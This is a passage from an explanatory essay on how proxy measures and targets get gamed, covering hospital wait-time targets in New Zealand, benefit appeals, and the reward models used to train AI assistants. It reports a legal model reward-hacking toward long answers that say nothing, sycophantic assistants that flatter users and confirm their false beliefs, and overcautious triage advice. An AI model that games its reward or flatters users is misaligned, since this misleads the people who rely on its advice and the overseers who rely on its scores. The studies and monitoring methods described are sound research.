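Both monitors indicated a bad proxy, but the way the true reward was scored made the decline look small. A model that guesses at random averages zero because its right and wrong answers cancel out, which is the same score as a model that never answers. From the figures in the table, the average true reward on the test questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, while the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. Counting unanswered questions would have been a simpler and better way to detect the problem.

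The regret gap can also miss a failure that begins immediately. Suppose that, from the start, the true reward falls by 0.5 every time the proxy rises by 1. Then $\alpha$ is −2, and the regret gap is 1 − (−2)(−0.5) = 0, however long the decline lasts. This is a realistic worry because the legal model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 of training to 33% at step 45. The drop came within the first tenth of the 476 steps, when the two rewards were supposed to be moving together.

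The correlation has a different blind spot, because it ignores averages. Suppose a help line scores three agents in January and again in June:

| | Agents' scores | Problems solved per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2, 4, 6 | 60, 70, 80 |
| June | 6, 8, 10 | 40, 50, 60 |

The correlation is a perfect 1 in both months, since agents with higher scores solve more problems. But the average score has risen from 4 to 8, while the average number of problems solved has fallen from 70 to 50. The correlation can also drop to zero without anything being wrong, if every agent becomes excellent and the remaining differences between them are mostly luck. A rolling correlation therefore tests for ranking errors, and a plot of the two averages is a better test for divergence over time.

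Both monitors need a true reward. Sahoo and Shenk had one because their questions came with correct answers. A help line could estimate one from its callback survey.

They also tried a monitor that didn't require knowing the correct answers, which scored how lawyerly a response looked. The score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to near its maximum during training and could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. A monitor shouldn't rely on the same features as the proxy it is supposed to check.

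### Heaps and favourite digits

People who adjust records to meet a threshold often leave a pattern. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for three such patterns in the records of four hospitals.

The first check was of the final digits of recorded stays. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a stay of exactly 360, the last minute that meets the six-hour target. At one hospital, that share peaked at 24% in 2011. In a batch of 200 such records, 48 would show exactly 360 minutes instead of the expected 20, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

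They then measured the heap of cases just inside the threshold. If $a$ is the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the deadline, $b$ the percentage in the 15 minutes before that and $c$ the percentage in the 15 minutes after the deadline, the height of the heap is

$$a-\frac{b+c}{2}.$$

With values of 9%, 4% and 2%, for example, the height is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only one hospital had a visible heap, and it was small. By 2012 the heaps were about 4 points high at three hospitals and over 8 at the fourth.

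The last pattern was a large number of very short stays. At one hospital, 24% of emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes. Most of them went straight to the short-stay unit after a referral from their family doctor, but the hospital counted them as emergency patients who had left on time. This raised the hospital's score only slightly. It reported 97.8% of patients on time at the end of 2012. If very short stays made up 24% of patients then too, leaving them all out would lower the score to about 97.1%, still above the target.

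As in England, staff who really hurry can cause a cluster in the recorded times, and they will also produce more stays of 360 minutes than of 361. A stricter test would compare 360 with 357, 358 and 359, since real hurrying should increase all four, while people who invent a time tend to pick the round number. Interviews in New Zealand provided stronger evidence, because staff at all four hospitals described marking patients as gone on the computer while the patients were still in the department.

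The hospital with the lowest official score, 84.8%, was the one where some staff objected to the false entries. A ministry that looked only at the scores would have ranked a relatively honest hospital last. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute high levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives.

Analysts should run these tests separately for each organisation. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* points out that hospitals probably game a target in different ways, which can make the gaming undetectable in national totals. The tests also lose some of their value once staff know about them, because someone entering a false time can type 357 minutes as easily as 360.

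### Complaints and appeals

Complaints and appeals can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. When an Australian tribunal decided that Robodebt's income averaging couldn't prove a debt, its reasoning applied to every debt the government had calculated that way. One well-reasoned decision can therefore justify an investigation.

Appeals are a poor guide to how common mistakes are. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 250 of them win. The agency's error rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the other 9,500 people would have won, to 97.5%, if all of them would have. The 50% success rate can't be applied to people who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases or good lawyers are more likely to appeal.

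The agency can estimate how many of its 10,000 refusals were wrong by asking an independent reviewer to reconsider a random 400 of the 9,500 that nobody appealed. If 40 of the 400 are wrong, then about 950 of the 9,500 are. Adding the 250 mistakes found on appeal gives a total of about 1,200, or 12% of all refusals, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The people who don't appeal are often those who most need help. Some never learn about the decision, like the Zambian farmers who didn't know they were insured. Others are too ill, busy or frightened to challenge an official. People who benefit from a mistake have no reason to appeal, so appeals mostly reveal mistakes that leave people worse off.

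Appeal and complaint figures can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. Free legal advice may increase appeals, and an agency can reduce the share of its decisions that a tribunal overturns by conceding the appellants' strongest cases before a hearing. Rewarding managers for fewer complaints gives them a reason to make complaining harder.

### Checking on the ground

In an independent ground check, someone with no stake in the result measures the outcome again. In a hospital, the checker could compare when the emergency department recorded a patient as leaving with when the ward recorded the patient as arriving. New Zealand had no such check, and Tenbensel and colleagues consider gaming an inevitable consequence.

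Even a small random check can strongly deter falsification. If a hospital has falsified 60 records and auditors examine a random 5% of all its records, they have about a 95% chance of examining at least one false record.

However, the check has to test the right thing. Sahoo and Shenk checked whether the case names in their model's responses had a plausible format. All 12 passed, including one that appeared five times and looked like a memorised pattern. Someone would have to look the cases up in a legal database to find out which ones exist.

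### Does the system change anything?

Even when a system predicts accurately from a sound label, it helps people only if someone acts on its predictions and the action works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. A study without random assignment found that the system had little or no effect on their success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

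The most reliable way to measure a system's effect is to use it in a randomly chosen set of cases and not in the others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it calls the first such real-world trial of risk scores for judges. For 30 months from 2017, every case in the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a Public Safety Assessment score, but chance determined whether the judge saw it. Comparing the two groups showed how the score affected decisions and outcomes, which a check of its accuracy couldn't have done. Seeing the score made little difference to decisions overall, or to later arrests and missed hearings. It made judges more lenient towards women, and its effect did not differ significantly by race.

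Such a trial has a score for every case, so researchers can also ask whether the judge was needed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a method for comparing a judge alone, a judge who sees the score, and the score alone.

Trials of this kind need many cases because the effects are usually small. Detecting a fall in missed hearings from 15% to 14% would take about 19,400 defendants in each group, by the formula for survey waves. A trial's results may also not hold when a system expands. One digital health service did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because its limited staff couldn't respond as quickly to more patients. An agency should therefore keep a small random comparison group after launch, if that is ethical.

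Researchers can randomise days instead of individual people. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to either routine care or an AI tool that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The trial's main outcome is the time to lung cancer diagnosis, which is closer to what patients need than the tool's accuracy but is still a proxy for survival.

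When researchers cannot randomise, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends describing the trial they would have liked to run and reproducing it as closely as possible from existing records. The description should state who is eligible, what staff do after an alert and when follow-up begins.

Comparing decisions before and after a launch is easier but less reliable, because other things may change at the same time. It can still reveal differences between groups. From June 2011, Kentucky required judges to give more weight to risk scores before trial. Judges then released more defendants without demanding money, but the short-term increase was 30% larger for white defendants than for Black defendants at low risk, and 62% larger at moderate risk. Before the change, the racial difference had been negligible.

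Good evaluations are uncommon, at least in medicine. *From bedside to bench* calls studies of the impact of predictive AI "concerningly scarce", even for tools that clinics use routinely. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, found that none of the trials it covered measured patient-reported outcomes, so those trials can show whether AI improved the clinical outcomes they measured but not whether patients felt better.

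### Changing or combining measures

An agency that finds a gap can replace the measure. New Zealand, for example, could have switched its target to the total stay. Manheim notes that a new source of data can temporarily prevent gaming, and Tenbensel and colleagues advise adapting measures that show signs of wearing out after two or three years. Changing a measure makes it harder to compare results over time, so an agency should run both measures together for a while, which costs more. The agency also has to change everything that depends on the measure. When Madhya Pradesh adopted satellite estimates of harvests but kept a baseline from the old records, some farmers' insurance payouts probably became less accurate.

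Combining several measures can protect things that a single measure leaves out. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, art doesn't affect the score, and Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop it. But staff find a complicated score harder to understand and act on. Combining measures also fails when the same form of gaming can raise all of them. Testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on tests, and the legal model's reward combined three measures that could all rise as the model wrote more.

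Adding a measure of the true outcome works better, but that measure needs enough weight. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, a bare "yes" earned about −1.1 from the proxy, while the average response late in training earned about 1. They calculate that a correct answer would have to earn more than about 2 extra points for a short correct response to compete with a long one that gave no answer. They also suggest two simpler fixes, asking for the answer first and ending the reward for length before responses reach the limit.

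### Audits and undisclosed measures

Random audits let an agency keep a useful measure while making it riskier to falsify records. They take staff time, and Hamblin and Shuker (2020) warn in *Beyond Targets* that collecting data about data collection is expensive. They also argue that tighter control can deepen the distrust between governments and hospitals that encourages gaming. They would prefer hospitals, patients and the government to agree on local measures that serve national goals. That might reduce the motive to cheat, but it would make hospitals harder to compare. Audits can also turn into a formality, as some of the field checks in Madhya Pradesh apparently did.

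Another option is to keep the measure secret, as examiners do when they tell students the subject but not the questions. A help line could publish ten possible measures and pick two at random at the end of the year to decide bonuses. Agents would then have less reason to game any one measure, but their pay would depend more on luck. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Manheim observes that people work out what counts by seeing who gets rewarded, and that students who know the usual types of exam question have an advantage even when the questions change each year. Secret measures are especially hard to justify in public services, because someone who loses a benefit needs to know the reason for the decision to challenge it.

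Choosing the measure after the work is done avoids leaks, but it also lets managers pick whichever measure supports a decision they have already made. They can reduce that risk by publishing the possible measures in advance and letting an outsider choose.

### Stopping early and withdrawing a target

Neth's advice to optimise a proxy only until things get worse might have suited New Zealand's target. According to Tenbensel and colleagues, the real improvements came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. But stopping early gives up any real gains that might have come later. And it can only limit the damage when results worsen from the start, as with the legal model, whose accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints.

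A milder version is to reward people for reaching a fixed standard instead of for the highest possible score. Manheim expects salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a set number of sales to be less likely to pester customers than those competing to sell the most. But a limit can also become a target, as it did when regulators capped the hours that flight crews could be on duty. Airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim suggests that some crews may now be more overworked than before.

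Withdrawing a target ends the incentive to game it but also the pressure to improve. After a change of government in 2017, New Zealand stopped publishing hospitals' results against the six-hour target, although hospitals still had to monitor them. A later government brought the target back. The New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026) reports that 76.3% of patients left within six hours between April and June 2026, up from 73.9% a year earlier. The health minister, Simeon Brown, says health care declined sharply after the previous government removed the targets.

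The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pandemic came in the same period. Some of the earlier scores also included patients whom staff had recorded as leaving earlier than they did, so part of the decline may reflect more honest records. If New Zealand had first withdrawn the target from a random half of its hospitals, and kept measuring total stays at all of them, it would have a much better idea of the target's effect.

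## Do AI assistants that score well help the people who ask them for advice?

A company that runs an AI assistant usually knows only what its users typed and, sometimes, whether they pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A hospital can check what happened to patients after they left the emergency department, but the company usually can't tell whether a user who asked about chest pain went to hospital, went to bed, or closed the window before reaching the important advice. Developers use people's ratings both to train assistants and to judge them, so it matters how closely those ratings match the help people get.

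### How ratings become an objective function

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. People can't read the enormous number of answers that training involves, so developers train another model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, and the usual assumption is that

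$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This has the same form as the Rasch model behind the food insecurity scale, with two answers in place of a person and a question, so an answer one point ahead has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now add other material, such as examples that AI generates from a written set of principles, but that human feedback is still central.

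The target outcome is help, the label is a rater's choice, and the proxy is the reward model's prediction of that choice. A high score can mislead if the prediction is wrong, or if it correctly predicts that the rater will prefer an answer that doesn't help.

### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied the effects of reward models' wrong guesses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers to score well on the small models and tracked how the large model scored them.

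The simplest way to optimise is to have the assistant write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the answers that survive this selection and the assistant's ordinary answers. For the best of $n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. True quality, measured from the assistant's starting level, closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

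where $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ is how quickly the gains wear off. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 answers then raises true quality by 1, which is the most this reward model can deliver. Keeping the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66, although the winning answer has a higher proxy score. The OpenAI researchers chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

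When they trained the assistant by reinforcement learning instead, the curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalising the assistant for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. Ordinary noise in the proxy (the regressional mechanism) can't explain the fall, because with such noise true quality would have kept rising.

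The "true" quality in these curves was another model's score. The experiment shows that a small model's imitation of a large one becomes less accurate when another system is optimized against it, but it doesn't measure how far the large model's scores were from what people wanted. The large model also labelled every pair consistently, which people don't do.

Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate it.

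Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can go with a given amount of data. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

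The smaller of the two sets the limit. If data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the gain by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support doesn't raise the gain and risks making the answers worse. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws from a bell curve, much like the health ministry's problem of choosing the best of 100 clinics.

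Developers can therefore limit this kind of failure if they gather enough comparisons and stop in time. But the formula treats the judge's preferences as the truth, so it can't help when people prefer the wrong answer or when a good answer doesn't reach the person who needs it.

### A good answer that people didn't get

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group using internet search engines.

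Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to language models and to 1,298 participants, some of whom used the models. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), the models alone identified the right condition 94.9% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. When asked what the person in the scenario should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and participants using them less than 44.2%. Participants using a model did no better than the control group on either question.

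Some of the loss happened because people left out details from the scenario, and some because they dropped correct suggestions. DHInsights reports that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per scenario, of which 34% were correct, while people's final answers listed an average of 1.33. The models therefore made about 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation (2.21 × 0.34), so at most about 75% of conversations contained one. This means at least 20 of the 60 percentage points were lost during the conversation, and up to 40 were lost afterwards, when people didn't pick out the correct suggestion from the wrong ones on the screen.

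The participants were pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has a better reason to read to the end, so the trial may exaggerate the loss. But real patients are sometimes frightened, confused or in pain, which could make the loss larger. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, a cheap and popular way to test an assistant, but the results didn't predict how people would do.

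### Have newer models narrowed the difference?

The assistants available in late 2026 are far more capable than the three models in the Oxford trial, which date from 2024, but their users don't necessarily make better decisions. Recent studies have mostly tested models without users or addressed a different question, so it is uncertain whether the difference in performance between models and their users has narrowed.

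One cause of the difference was still present in July 2026, when Hua and colleagues tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients who opened with vague messages. One wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". This patient later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. Across the four patients, 9 of the 12 first replies included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

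A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced that number to zero, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The models did better once a patient revealed a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help. They corrected such plans in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction and in all 9 with it. The test is small, with one run per case, and early advice to take sips of water isn't necessarily dangerous. But it shows why a model's good diagnosis from a complete description can be a poor predictor of how it handles a first conversation. Doctors get much of their information by asking. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, a doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

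*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 versions on real cases and found that newer ones were, on average, no more accurate than older ones at advising people when to see a doctor. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode recommended medical care in every case that needed it, but also in 99% of the cases that people could have handled at home. An earlier model, o4-mini-high, recognised about half of the cases that didn't need care but missed 14% of those that did.

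OpenAI launched a dedicated service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found the opposite fault, with the service advising people in more than half of emergencies to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The two findings are compatible, because advice to see a doctor soon is overcautious for a cold but not urgent enough for a haemorrhage. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used real conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, likewise found no improvement in safety as OpenAI upgraded its models.

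A randomised study by Google involved real users preparing for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 conversations that 802 American adults held between November 2025 and May 2026. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some got a plain chatbot and others got a version instructed to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up a list of questions.

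| Share of conversations | Plain chatbot | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| User felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| User felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| User was satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

The structured version was clearly better on all of these, but everyone in the study prepared with AI, so the study can't show whether either version was better than preparing with pen and paper. Feeling prepared is also only a proxy for a useful appointment. Participants completed a survey immediately after only 460 of the conversations, and two weeks after only 95.

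Clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with the user's own ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two measure different things. This fits the Oxford result, in which medically sound answers often failed to reach the user. A company therefore can't use either rating as a substitute for the other.

### Advice about law, crops and business

People without a lawyer also turn to chatbots, and they tend to like the advice they get. In experiments published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on an AI model's advice than on a lawyer's. This measures how persuasive the advice is, and people may be equally willing to act on advice that loses their case.

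Courts already record better measures of whether an assistant helps people. In Los Angeles, where few defendants respond to debt collection cases, researchers could offer an assistant to a random half of defendants and compare how many in each half responded in time, how many lost by default and how much they ended up owing. Asking lawyers to grade the assistant's answers would miss the people who never understood that they had to file anything.

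Researchers have measured the results of farming advice for longer, though mostly for advice that people wrote. In a 2019 review in *Science*, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined trials of advice sent to farmers' mobile phones and estimated that it raised yields by about 4%. A farming chatbot might do better, because it can answer the farmer's own question, or worse, because it can answer wrongly. Researchers could find out by weighing the harvests of farmers with and without access to the chatbot, but not by counting the questions it answers, although that is easier.

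Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, then followed their revenues and profits for five months. On average the adviser made no difference. But businesses that were doing well at the start gained just over 15%, while those that were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off than similar businesses without it.

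Both groups asked for advice and got it. The researchers tentatively suggest that struggling owners asked about harder problems. Auditors might have judged the answers sensible, and users might have said they liked them, even while the owners in most difficulty were losing money. The researchers needed a comparison group and five months of accounts to find that the same assistant's value differed between the two groups.

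### When people prefer the answer that serves them worse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small comparison before the launch had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' reactions.

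Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it. Yet they rated that advice higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so training a model on those ratings would reward flattery.

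The experiments measured what people said they would do, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the people giving the ratings could hardly have judged well whether an apology was due, since they had heard only their own side.

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two people from Anthropic, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, by whether each could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that strangers were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic interest, and the user seemed to send them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared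 in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it too sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

These ratings record users' approval at the time, before most consequences could appear. In about 50 conversations, users reported sending messages that the assistant had drafted, and many regretted it at once. In about 50 others, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs and acted on them. Most still held those beliefs, so their ratings would probably have stayed high. The study did not measure how the people who gave a thumbs-up were doing later. It also can't rule out that many users want somebody else to decide, and would still want that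 after thinking it over.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

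People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, but the groups did not differ by the follow-up. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the result shows only that the advice did no more for well-being than talking about a hobby. It doesn't show that the advice was useless. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of one conversation's effect, since a person who asked for a pay rise may be better off without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire. But when the researchers asked directly whether following the advice had made people feel better, the two groups gave similar answers.

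Ratings can also change without any change in the assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version with access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a long questionnaire, and others used a version with no information about them. People's impressions of how useful, competent and close the model was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. If a company adds a memory feature and its users' ratings change over the following week, the change may therefore come from familiarity. The company would need a comparison group without the feature to separate the two effects.

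### Can tests of a model show how it will work in use?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn such findings into a general argument about alignment, which roughly means whether an AI system does what serves the people it is for. How a system behaves in use depends on the model $M$, on what surrounds it $S$ (its instructions, memory, tools and screen design), and on the context $C$ (who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision):

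$$B=f(M,S,C).$$

Suppose two clinics install the same model. One passes each question straight to it, while the other makes it ask about medicines and allergies before it answers. The two systems behave differently when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, and no test of the model alone could predict which clinic's patients are safer. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want developers to state whether their evidence covers the trained model, its responses to fixed questions, its conversations with people, or its use in a real organisation.

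They also found that none of 16 well-known tests of AI models scores whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gives even partial credit for users' control over how the model works. In an experiment, they gave three models the same instruction to help users check answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. So a company can't assume that instructions that work with one model will work with another.

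The logic is sound, and the Google study supports it, since changing only the instructions raised by 17 percentage points the share of users who felt prepared. But it proves a fairly modest point. Tests of the model can still rule out a bad one, because a model that gets a drug interaction wrong when tested alone will probably get it wrong in most products. The experiment with three models scored transcripts and didn't measure whether anyone checked an answer or made a better decision as a result, so by its own standard it provides little evidence about real use.

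Companies already measure directly how people use their AI assistants. They record what people click, how long they stay and whether they come back, and they compare versions on random groups of users, with a size and realism no academic test can match. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but argue that such figures measure whether a system meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. Still, they say the best way forward may be to standardise what companies already do.

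OpenAI's withdrawn update supports their side of the dispute. The company had compared versions on real users before the launch, but the comparison favoured the wrong version because it measured what people liked. The reply is still right about the method, because a company that can randomly assign two versions to thousands of people can also ask them later how they fared and find out which group was better off.

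The difficult part is getting people to answer. Google's study invited people through an app notification and got follow-up reports for only 11% of its conversations. The British trial recruited participants through a paid research platform and kept about 95% of them. A large AI company could easily afford to pay a few thousand randomly chosen users to report what they did with the advice and how it turned out.
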